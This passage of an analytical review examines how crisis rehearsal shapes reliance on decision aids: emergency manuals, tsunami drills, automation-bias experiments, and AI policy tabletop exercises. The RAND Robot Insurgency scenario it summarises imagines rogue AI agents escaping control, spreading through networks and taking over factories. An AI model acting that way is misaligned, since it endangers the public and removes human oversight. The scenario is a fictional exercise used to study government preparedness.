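The broadest evidence on how hospitals introduce manuals comes from an American survey by Alidina and colleagues. They wrote to 12,722 people who had downloaded a manual or a set of crisis checklists and analysed 368 responses from facilities that had put one into use. Respondents said whether staff used the aid regularly during suitable events and which of eight steps the facility had completed: presenting the aid at meetings, forming a team from several professions, adapting the aid to local needs, piloting it, training staff, retraining them, monitoring use, and extending it beyond the operating room.

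| Steps completed | Respondents | Reported regular use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 10 (26%) |
| 1 | 52 | 19 (37%) |
| 2 | 67 | 41 (61%) |
| 3 | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| 4 | 45 | 38 (84%) |
| 5 | 35 | 27 (77%) |
| 6 | 42 | 39 (93%) |
| 7 | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| 8 | 13 | 12 (92%) |

(The paper's text attributes the 26% to facilities that had completed one step, but the counts show that it belongs to those that had completed none.)

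After adjusting for other factors, Alidina and colleagues found that each additional step went with 57% higher odds of regular use. Odds are the number of facilities with regular use divided by the number without it, so they grow faster than percentages do. Starting from the facilities with no steps, eight increases of 57% give:

Odds = 10/29 × 1.57⁸ ≈ 12.7

Share with regular use = 12.7/13.7 ≈ 93%

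This is almost exactly the share that facilities with all eight steps reported, although the match is partly luck because the model also adjusts for factors such as facility size. The formula doesn't show that nearly all of the rise came with the first four steps.

Only two of the eight steps are training, and the survey did not measure how much of it was hands-on. A facility could complete several steps through meetings alone. The more specific results do favour practice. Facilities with regular use were more likely to have used the manual in emergency drills. Respondents who said that time to train staff had helped had nearly four times the odds of reporting regular use (plausible range 1.2 to 11 times).

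Confounding by enthusiastic senior doctors is a serious problem here, since a head of anaesthesia who believes in checklists may be the reason a hospital both took the steps and used the checklists. In this survey, support from leaders was associated with about three times the odds of regular use. The researchers adjusted for this support, but they measured it only by each respondent's opinion of whether leaders had helped, which is too crude to remove the whole effect. Causation may also have run the other way, since a hospital has more reason to extend a manual to other departments if staff already use it.

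The same person reported both the steps and the use, so an enthusiast could easily have exaggerated both. Only 14.1% of the people contacted responded, and those who had succeeded may have been more willing to answer. Of the 1,700 people who completed the survey, the analysis excluded the 709 whose operating rooms were not using the aid they had downloaded. The results can suggest what distinguishes successful introductions from disappointing ones, but they don't show how often American hospitals use manuals.

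Follow-up interviews with 37 respondents show more clearly what practice might change. Some described colleagues who thought consulting a manual would make them look weak or incompetent, and others described colleagues who believed they had everything memorised. Alidina and colleagues cite a study in which, after training, doctors no longer felt that using an aid reflected a lack of competence. That feeling is the flood director's fifth obstacle, and a lecture is poorly suited to removing it because people need to see their colleagues open the manual without losing anyone's respect.

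### Tsunami drills and tsunami talks

None of the hospital studies compares people who practised with people who only heard a talk in the same real emergency. *Effect of tsunami drill experience on evacuation behavior* (Nakaya, Nemoto and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison for the 2011 tsunami in Japan, although it concerns evacuation, not the use of a decision aid. It is based on a November 2012 survey of adults in Shichigahama, a badly damaged coastal town. Of the 2,314 people in the analysis, 1,560 (67%) had evacuated after the earthquake.

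People who had taken part in a tsunami drill had about twice the odds of evacuating (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.53 to 2.61). This means they were less than twice as likely to evacuate. If 60 out of 100 people without a drill evacuated, an odds ratio of 1.99 would imply about 75 out of 100 with one. Among people inside the area that flooded, the odds ratio was 3.46, according to Tohoku University's announcement of the results (2018). Attending a lecture on earthquakes and tsunamis, hearing people talk about them and taking part in an earthquake drill made no significant difference.

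Cautious people may be more likely to attend drills, and they might have evacuated anyway. Turnout at Japanese drills is often low, which leaves room for such self-selection. Among neighbourhood groups in Miyagi prefecture that had held evacuation drills before the disaster, only 9% had attracted more than 80% of their residents. General caution is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because cautious people presumably also go to lectures and earthquake drills, and those activities did not predict evacuation. But the people who chose tsunami drills may well have been cautious about tsunamis in particular, since somebody who lives near the harbour has more reason to attend.

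The study also relied on people's memories 20 months later, and it could not include anyone who had died. Still, it is probably the best evidence that practice has an effect that a talk does not. It also suggests that the benefit is narrow, because earthquake drills did not make people more likely to flee a tsunami, even though they took place in the same town and often with the same neighbours.

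Other studies of drills found no effect. In *Factors Affecting Survival in Tsunami Evacuation*, Mahdavian, Koyama and colleagues (2015) reported that experience of drills had no effect on whether people evacuated in time in 2011, and that experience of a similar disaster made timely evacuation less likely. They suspected that people had become complacent. A year earlier, a tsunami from Chile had reached the same coast but was much smaller than expected, so many people had evacuated unnecessarily. Their short conference paper gives no sample size for this finding. They also note that people in Japan practise evacuation from childhood. If nearly everyone has some experience of drills, an effect will be hard to detect in a survey.

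*People's Response to Potential Natural Hazard-Triggered Technological Threats after a Sudden-Onset Earthquake* found no relationship in Indonesia between evacuating immediately and having joined a drill or other preparedness activity. About a third of respondents had joined one. The question grouped drills with every other kind of preparedness activity. The Shichigahama results suggest this is a mistake, because including lectures would dilute any effect of practice.

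News reports can leave a stronger impression than these statistics. After an earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024, all 90 residents of one district in the city of Suzu, most of them elderly, reached higher ground within five minutes. The Japan Times (2024) credited years of drills. Practice seems the most likely explanation, but reporters had little reason to visit a district that had drilled just as often but evacuated slowly.

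### How long the effect lasts

An organisation that pays for practice also needs to know how soon to repeat it. In the hospital that asked about the manual after every case, total use around crises fell from 145 cases in the first six months to 42 in the period a year later. Six years after the introduction, it was 57. Much of the early use may have been curiosity about something new. Use in cardiac arrests, where the manual mattered most, did not fall comparably. But with only 13 arrests in the first and last periods, the true rate of use in each could have been anywhere from about 27% to 80%, so a substantial decline could have gone unnoticed.

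*Emergency manual peri-crisis use six years following implementation* reports that the hospital sustained this level without intensive extra effort, and suggests that growing acceptance of manuals may explain it. New staff see colleagues using the manual and learn to do the same. In the survey by Alidina and colleagues, just under 10% of respondents at facilities that had introduced an aid said clinicians had used it at first but had not kept it up.

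Skills that people must perform from memory fade much faster. Siddiqui and colleagues cite research in which knowledge of advanced life support declined significantly within six months of certification, and some people who had passed the test could not pass it again four months later. The difference makes sense because someone who uses a manual only has to remember that it exists and where it hangs, and can read the rest.

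*Best Location and Reader Role in Usage of Emergency Manuals* reports similar evidence from a survey of experienced users at seven Chinese hospitals. 90% of respondents said they had used a manual in a critical event in the past year, but only 48% had reviewed it during that time. About two-thirds had a copy on their phones. For people who already know a checklist well, having it within reach may matter more than studying it again.

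None of these studies compared refreshers at different intervals, and Nakaya and colleagues left the best frequency of drills to future research. The right interval probably depends on how much the user has to remember. A hospital with a manual on the wall of every operating room might need only training for new staff and an occasional simulation. The flood director has to log in, enter the right data and interpret a probability, which is more like performing life support than reading a card. If her skills fade about as fast as life support skills do, an annual exercise would leave her out of practice for much of the year, and a short session every three or four months would be safer.

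## Whether practice teaches sound reliance or overreliance

A flood director who practises with her model every three months will probably open it more readily in a real flood, and may also believe it more readily. Sound reliance means following an aid when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Overruling an aid can also lead to mistakes. Suppose an aid gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases, so a user who always follows it is right 90 times. Another user has learned in training to distrust it. She corrects 6 of the 10 wrong answers but also overrules 10 of the 90 right ones, so she is right 80 + 6 = 86 times. Her training reduced her overreliance but made her decisions slightly less accurate. A full test of rehearsal would count both kinds of mistake, but the main experiments have concentrated on overreliance.

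### Letting the aid fail in training

Much of the evidence comes from one laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology, where volunteers look after the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When a valve blocks or a sensor breaks, a program called AFIRA announces the fault and names its cause. The volunteers can accept the diagnosis immediately or first click on tank levels, flow rates and graphs to check it. Checking takes some effort, because each reading disappears after ten seconds and the volunteers have two other small jobs to do at the same time.

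In an early experiment with 24 people, some trainees saw a diagnostic program give wrong diagnoses during practice, while others were only told that it could make mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that the first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. When the program gave a wrong diagnosis in the test that followed, those who accepted it tended to be the people who had been checking least. Practice with failures reduced careless checking but did not eliminate it, and the sample was too small to show how many errors such practice would prevent.

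*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment, with 88 engineering students. All of them had spent about four hours learning to find faults without the program and had passed a test. The researchers told them that the program was reliable but imperfect, and that they should check every diagnosis. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The program then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving a wrong diagnosis at the end. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

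| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier error | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier error | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Everyone had heard the warning, so the difference comes from having seen the program fail. The probability of a gap this wide by chance is about 5% on an exact test, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Students who saw a longer run of correct diagnoses were not significantly more gullible.

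Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early error opened 97% of the readings needed for a full check, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the program fell sharply after the error and recovered slowly, and it had not reached the other group's level by the final failure. The effect therefore lasted about two hours, much less than the gap between most exercises and the next crisis. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also concluded that failures affect reliance more than successes do. However, one of their two experiments appears to use the same data, so it adds little independent support.

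Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading needed to refute it. When the researchers asked what those readings had shown, 4 of the 5 seemed to have looked at them without taking in the information. Telling these students to check before accepting a diagnosis would not have helped, because they were already checking. An instructor who reviewed only their click records would not have noticed a problem.

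Unlike many users, the Berlin students could also diagnose the faults themselves and see the true readings with one click. The flood director can compare her model with the river gauge, but a minister who receives a forecast about another government's intentions may have nothing similar to check it against. Teaching people to check a decision aid is of little use unless the rehearsal also teaches them what to check it against.

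### Practising with the wrong kind of failure

An aid can fail by giving bad advice or by not raising an alarm when it should. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether practice with one kind of failure helps with the other. They warned 24 engineering students that the aid could fail, and later excluded one who had not followed instructions. For about half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training. After each 20-minute practice session, the experimenter told the students how well they had detected the faults. Everybody then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred.

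When the program failed to report the tenth fault, 80% of the group that had only received a warning did not notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had met unreported faults in training. When it missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned almost everything from a single failure on the job that the second had learned in practice. With rehearsal, however, the first failure happened where it could do no harm. This matters a great deal for a tool meant for rare emergencies, because a government may not get a second chance to learn.

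The program misdiagnosed the final fault, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, in almost equal numbers from the two groups. Practice with missed alarms had made people watch the instruments more closely but had not made them more critical of what the program told them. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. In the laboratory's earlier work, by contrast, people who practised with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not look at the instruments more often when the alarm was quiet.

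Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) left a longer gap of one week between training and test. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. One group had a fully reliable program, another had a program that misdiagnosed faults, and the third had one that missed them. In the test, all three groups faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust created by the training also disappeared during the test session. These results are a reason for caution about how long the effects of an afternoon's training will last, since even a week is a short gap for an emergency agency.

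For the flood director, a silent failure would be a flash flood that the model did not predict, and bad advice would be a forecast that named the wrong streets. Rehearsing one may leave her unprepared for the other. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of all of an aid's main functions. This is feasible for a program that only detects and diagnoses faults. A general AI assistant summarises, calculates, searches and forecasts, and it can fail in different ways at each of these tasks, so exercises could cover only a sample of the possible failures.

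*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, which arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Beginners, experts and teams are all susceptible. These conclusions are compatible with the Berlin results if "simple practice" means more hours with an aid that works and "prevent" means eliminate. Even in the more successful experiment, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the program fail still followed its next error. Together, these findings suggest that ordinary practice does little to prevent overreliance, while practice with failures reduces it for the kind of failure people have already encountered.

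### When the emergency comes without an announcement

In many exercises, participants know what is about to happen. Airlines rehearse emergencies more regularly than almost any other industry, and pilots often know which failures the examiner will use at a periodic check. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their required training, presenting each one both in its familiar form and unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions. When the same emergencies surprised them, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots.

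A pilot who knows that an engine will fail practises the response but gets no practice in noticing the failure or working out what it is. Similarly, if the instructor in a flood drill says "now open the model", the director practises logging in but not remembering to open the model, which was the first of her five obstacles.

The Dutch researcher Annemarie Landman found similar problems when she surprised airline pilots with a stall in a simulator. One pilot said he had expected a different task and had to change his frame of mind quickly. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned only from predictable, scripted scenarios are "brittle" and may fail in an emergency. She added that her study had shown the danger but not how to train people for it.

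She then tested a remedy with 20 airline pilots, who flew a simulated light aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Each pilot practised 14 short flights with engine or rudder failures. Ten pilots knew beforehand what would fail and repeated each type of failure several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, at least on the first flight of each pair. Their instructors mixed up the types of failure and varied the wind, the timing and the side on which the engine failed. All 20 then took a test at a different airport, where one engine slowly lost power and the rudder later stopped working properly. To land safely, the pilots had to combine what they had practised in a new way.

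The pilots with the varied programme took longer to identify the failures during practice, but in the surprise test they understood the problem better and flew better. An organiser who judged the two programmes by how smoothly practice went would have chosen the worse one. This is a serious problem for crisis exercises, because organisers and their superiors usually see only the exercise itself.

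In another surprise test, however, the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a failure nobody had practised, and the two groups did about equally well. Variety had improved the pilots' understanding of engine and rudder failures but had not made them better at handling surprises in general. The groups were small, and the researchers moved three pilots between them to balance the groups' experience. The pilots flew without checklists, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about decision aids. Still, people who practise with an aid in varied conditions seem likely to understand better when it applies.

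### Crises between two chapters

An accurate aid can still fail to fit the crisis. Emergency manuals are organised by problem, but a real patient may have two problems at once or none that the manual lists. In the randomised trial in which teams did better with checklists, the researchers chose crises that the checklists covered. That was a reasonable first test, but it did not show how a manual affects a team when no page fits the crisis.

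Richard Urman, an anaesthetist in Boston, led a trial on this question. Its public registration, Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Using Emergency Manuals During Interprofessional Crisis Management* (2016), explains that earlier simulations had seen less use than expected, possibly because the scenario fell "halfway between" two chapters. The investigators predicted that a manual might not help in such cases and could even make care worse. A team might, for example, spend several minutes treating the nearest listed problem. (They registered the trial almost two years after it had begun, so the prediction is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks.)

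The results cover 95 simulations by 51 teams of practising anaesthetists. The researchers decided at random whether a manual was available. Teams treated either a reaction to a blood transfusion, which had its own chapter in the manual, or very low blood pressure that developed into septic shock, which did not. Having the manual made no measurable difference to how well teams diagnosed and treated either problem, or to their communication and teamwork.

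The one exception was a type of cardiac arrest in which the heart still has electrical activity but produces no pulse. Teams with the manual scored 1.3 points higher on resuscitation in the transfusion case (99% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.4). In the septic shock case the difference was 0.2 points (−0.7 to 1.1). The trial was too small to show that the manual helped more in one case than the other.

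The predicted harm did not appear, but neither did most of the expected benefit, even when the manual had the right chapter. The timing of use may explain this. Only about half the teams with a manual used it to any substantial degree, and many opened it only after the patient's heart had stopped, when both the problem and the right page were obvious. Before that, the patient's blood pressure was falling and the diagnosis was unclear. The trainees in Toronto almost never reached for a checklist in that sort of emergency. Some teams persisted with a wrong diagnosis whether or not they had a manual.

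Practice may hide this weakness if every simulated crisis has a matching chapter, because staff learn that finding the right page solves the problem. A few scenarios without a matching chapter would let them practise searching briefly, concluding that the manual does not apply, and moving on. No trial has tested whether such practice helps, though the results with pilots give some reason to expect it.

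### How a scenario can flatter a tool

The people who design an exercise often also want a tool or plan to succeed. They can arrange this without faking results, in ways such as choosing a crisis the tool covers, giving the tool complete data, or preventing the opponent from doing anything it cannot handle. Less obviously, if the designers of a flood exercise use the director's own forecasting model to decide which streets flood, its forecasts will come true every time, and she will leave with more confidence in the model than it deserves.

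The best-known dispute about a flattering scenario concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise that cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live units. US Joint Forces Command held it in the summer of 2002 to test new ways of fighting. One of them was Operational Net Assessment, a decision aid that relied on a large database about an enemy's military, economy and politics. Commanders were supposed to use it to predict how the enemy would respond to their actions.

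Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, which gave the American side few signals to intercept. He attacked first, with missiles and small boats, and sank more than a dozen American warships in the simulation. The controllers restored the fleet and continued. Later they made Van Riper switch on air-defence radars so that the American side could find and destroy them, and stopped him from shooting at aircraft bringing troops ashore. He gave up his command in protest and complained that a scripted victory would make untested ideas look proven.

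The organisers denied fixing the result. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it made more sense to restore the fleet than to waste almost two weeks of planned experiments. Live troops were also waiting to practise their part, which they could not have done if the war had ended on the first day. But Joint Forces Command later conceded in its own report that controllers had constrained the opponent to the point where the end of the exercise was scripted.

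Both sides had a point, because the exercise was meant both to train people and to test a plan. Restoring the fleet was sensible for training, since thousands of people still had procedures to practise. It could also have left the test intact if the controllers had recorded the first defeat as a result and let Van Riper try something else. The later restrictions did more damage because they removed the moves most likely to defeat the American plan, so its success was no longer good evidence for the plan or for the database behind it.

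The commanders who used the database may also have learned to trust it too much. A tool for predicting an enemy is most likely to fail when the enemy does something unusual, and the restrictions removed those situations from the exercise. Organizers can guard against this by letting someone with no stake in the tool control the opponent and write the scenario. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's proposal that outside experts challenge the design of pandemic exercises would serve a similar purpose.

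### Familiarity with AI

Unlike the Berlin program, AI assistants can explain their answers, and a fluent explanation may persuade people even when it is wrong. Research on how experience affects trust in AI began before these assistants were common. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had to identify aircraft in a military scenario, and some received advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst. They could then change their answers.

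People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to overreliance, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also lists a user's knowledge, experience and familiarity among the factors that influence automation bias. Its case study is Tesla's driver-assistance technology.

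If people follow this curve as they learn, a short introduction could do harm. A minister who had been wary of AI might trust it too much after a two-hour demonstration. But the survey compared different people at one time and did not train anyone. People who choose to learn a lot about AI may have been more careful to begin with.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate an assistant's answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for doctors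 whose recommendations were all correct.

Twenty hours of training clearly did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot rule out that the course helped somewhat. It also cannot show whether the doctors would have done better if the course had included planted errors, as the Berlin results suggest.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, by Fernandes and colleagues, points to another problem with general training. Participants used an AI assistant to solve reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. They did better than people usually do without help, but they overestimated their scores. Those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. This is again a correlation, but it suggests that knowing how AI works does not protect users from this kind of misjudgment.

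Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these studies, which may make practice harder to design. Organisers can easily plant absurd answers, but participants who learn to catch those may still accept a plausible forecast based on one outdated figure. The best errors to plant would probably be real ones from records of the current model's mistakes, and organisers would need to replace them whenever the model changed.

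### Designing the practice

These studies suggest four features for a rehearsal with a decision aid, with rather different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Feature | What the organisers do | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Varied scenarios | Change the cause, timing and setting of each crisis, and include some that the aid does not cover | Landman's trial with 20 pilots, who had no decision aid |
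| Surprise | Leave participants to notice the problem and decide for themselves whether to consult the aid | The same trial, which combined surprise with variety |
| Planted errors | Make the aid give wrong advice in some cases and miss a problem in others | Several small laboratory experiments, in which the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of error practised |
| A debrief on the aid | Compare its advice, and what people did with it, with what was true | Indirect, because feedback was only one part of the training in Berlin |

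Exercises with planted errors need a debrief, because participants who never discover that the aid was wrong can't learn from its mistake. The Berlin experimenters gave feedback after each practice session for this reason. The debrief should also cover cases in which the aid was right and somebody overruled it. Otherwise, the training may produce users who cause more errors by overruling the aid than they catch.

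The number of errors during training also matters. In Berlin, the program missed two of ten faults. If an aid normally fails once in a hundred cases but fails twice in ten during an exercise, people may remember the higher rate. Organisers can reduce this risk by telling participants in the debrief how often the aid fails in ordinary use, if that rate is known.

For the flood director, a good session might use six past situations without telling her which they are. In three, the model's forecast was sound. In the fourth it named the wrong streets, and in the fifth it gave no warning. The sixth is a cracked dam, which the model was not built to handle. Each time, she has to decide whether to open the model, what to compare it with and whether to evacuate. Afterwards, the instructor asks her what the gauge showed before revealing what happened. Her answer would show whether she had looked at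 the gauge without taking in the reading, the kind of lapse that Reichenbach and colleagues found.

Six cases are too few to judge a forecast expressed as a probability. If the model gives a street a 35% chance of flooding and the street stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. The director needs a longer record, such as 20 separate occasions on which the model gave a 35% chance. About 7 of them should have ended in a flood. If 12 did, she would have good reason to distrust the model's low figures, because 12 or more floods would occur only about 2% of the time if the model were accurate.

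The 20 occasions must come from different floods, since neighbouring streets tend to flood together. They must also be a fair sample of the model's forecasts. Cases picked because the model failed are useful for practising doubt, but organisers cannot use them to work out how much to doubt the model.

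## What AI crisis exercises rehearse now

Exercises about AI crises rarely give players anything like the flood director's model. Participants hear about an invented emergency, discuss it and recommend a response, and the only AI involved is usually part of the story. Whether that is a fault depends on the exercise's purpose. Organisers may want to explore a problem that nobody has faced yet, persuade participants that it is serious, find gaps such as a missing plan, or have people practise a response so that they do it better in a real crisis. One session can serve several of these purposes, but only practice counts as rehearsal, and current AI exercises offer little of it.

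### Two hours as the President's advisers

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a large series of exercises called Day After AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that, on one common definition, could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, wrote in October 2025 that the team had held 52 sessions in the past year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. At two hours a session, that averages 13 or 14 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations.

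*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in detail. Ten to sixteen people meet as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. Players don't have to prepare. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. Each player represents an office, such as the Treasury or the State Department, but need not imitate anyone who has held it.

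In the story, a cyberattack has struck self-driving cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. An expert briefs the players and answers questions but cannot say who is responsible. The players then discuss options their imaginary staff have drawn up and agree on what to tell the President.

The second turn is set a week later. The expert returns to report that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and have begun to take over factories, and nobody knows what they want. The group advises the President again, and the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. If the briefings and this review take half an hour, each player in a group of twelve has about seven and a half minutes to speak.

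In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and they would want to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, several players in all four sessions wanted the government to invest in tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

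An epistemic AI tool might be useful for working out who is behind an attack, but the players apparently had none. Smith and colleagues mention expert briefings and staff options, but no software for analysis or forecasting. The players learned who was responsible from the second briefing, so they got no practice in weighing new evidence about the culprit or asking how confident an analyst was. They also had little reason to doubt the expert, whose briefing came from the people who had written the story.

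A notetaker records the issues central to the discussion, the capabilities players want and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, they think the government needs, including needs they only imply. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several sessions. Girven wrote that the series was showing how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up, but the Robot Insurgency report does not measure the quality of any decision.

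The report does give the number of players of each kind, which adds up as follows.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
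| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and only seven of the 50 were or had been principals. Nine of the twelve people in the third session were junior analysts. RAND said it invited varied groups in order to collect ideas, and this mix was reasonable for that purpose. But most of the people who practised advising the President are unlikely to have to do so soon.

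RAND also ran the scenario four times, with different players each time. Each group went through the crisis only once, so the sessions were not drills.

### What the players asked for

The Robot Insurgency players wanted ways to trace attacks and to shut down particular robots and vehicles without switching off everything, as well as backup systems for finance, food and health care. They also wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up before any crisis. In the second turn, every group looked for ways to attack the AI agents, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

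Some of their questions were requests for forecasts. Every group wanted to know whether more attacks would come in the following days. Players also asked what an emergency shutdown would do to the economy and society, and two of the groups discussed how the public would react. A forecasting tool could at least have given a probability for each of these, which the players could have debated. Smith and colleagues treat the questions as needs for government analysis, and suggest that players in future sessions might be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. But a facilitator could imitate that ability by announcing the culprit, which would show how much a correct answer helps the group but not whether its members can use a tool that is sometimes wrong.

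One group pointed out that rogue AI agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so leaders would need another way to communicate. The same worry would apply to an AI assistant that the White House used over an ordinary network.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then said it had already crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI, and asked the government for support. The players had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the company's claim. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage were more willing to recommend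 an aggressive response that bypassed normal procedures.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an exercise played by 119 participants across ten sessions. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI had fundamentally changed the threat or only made an existing one worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

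RAND has also used the format for cyber and economic crises. One of the scenarios, according to Girven, is called Cyber Surprise. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, and the report concludes that this could overwhelm existing safety nets.

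RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran exercises in this format for governments in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. These officials were much closer to the people who would handle a real crisis than most of the Robot Insurgency players were.

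The officials faced a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that their government had funded and publicly backed. Acting against its developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a company that the state regarded as a strategic asset. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards and weights that anyone could download. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that would not affect copies of the rival model.

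The officials lost response time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree beforehand on thresholds for declaring one. They also wanted a baseline review of how exposed their infrastructure was. In the exercise they had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous the model was, so they wanted their own means of judging this. Shamir and colleagues add that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, so participants wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

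Such lists of requests need some caution. Players facing an attack of unknown origin will want to trace attacks, and players facing a virus will want to detect viruses. Notetakers who listen for missing capabilities and plans will also nearly always find some. Requests that recur in very different stories are more informative. Players in Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European sessions all wanted the government to be able to judge an AI system, or a claim about one, for itself. This was reasonable, since in each story the government knew less about AI than the companies that built it. RAND helped design all three exercises, though, so it would be useful to know whether the same request comes up in exercises designed by people with a different view of AI.

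RAND's summaries of Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift, the economic games and the European sessions do not mention any AI tool that players could consult. In the European sessions, an AI model caused the crisis, but players do not appear to have had one to help them think about it.

### Four teams and a roll of the dice

Intelligence Rising takes longer than RAND's exercises and lets the players decide far more. Its designers call it a tabletop exercise, but the teams compete, so it is also a wargame. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They took almost 200 hours in total, or between four and five hours each on average.

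Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its AI research among the projects on a chart of possible advances. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once and tells the teams how the world has changed.

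In a typical turn, the Alphabet team might publicly promise to put safety first while secretly assigning most of its researchers to a more powerful system. The Chinese government might use one of its two actions to break into Alphabet's network and copy the research. The American team, having spent the turn negotiating a treaty, would find out about neither. Such espionage and deception were common. In quite a few games, a team or alliance that was losing the race launched an attack to stop the leader.

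The most advanced technology on the chart is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Any team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe. More than one team often reaches it on the final turn, and a single unsafe system causes a bad ending for everyone. Suppose each system independently has an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure). The chance of a good ending is then 80% with one system, 64% with two and 51% with three.

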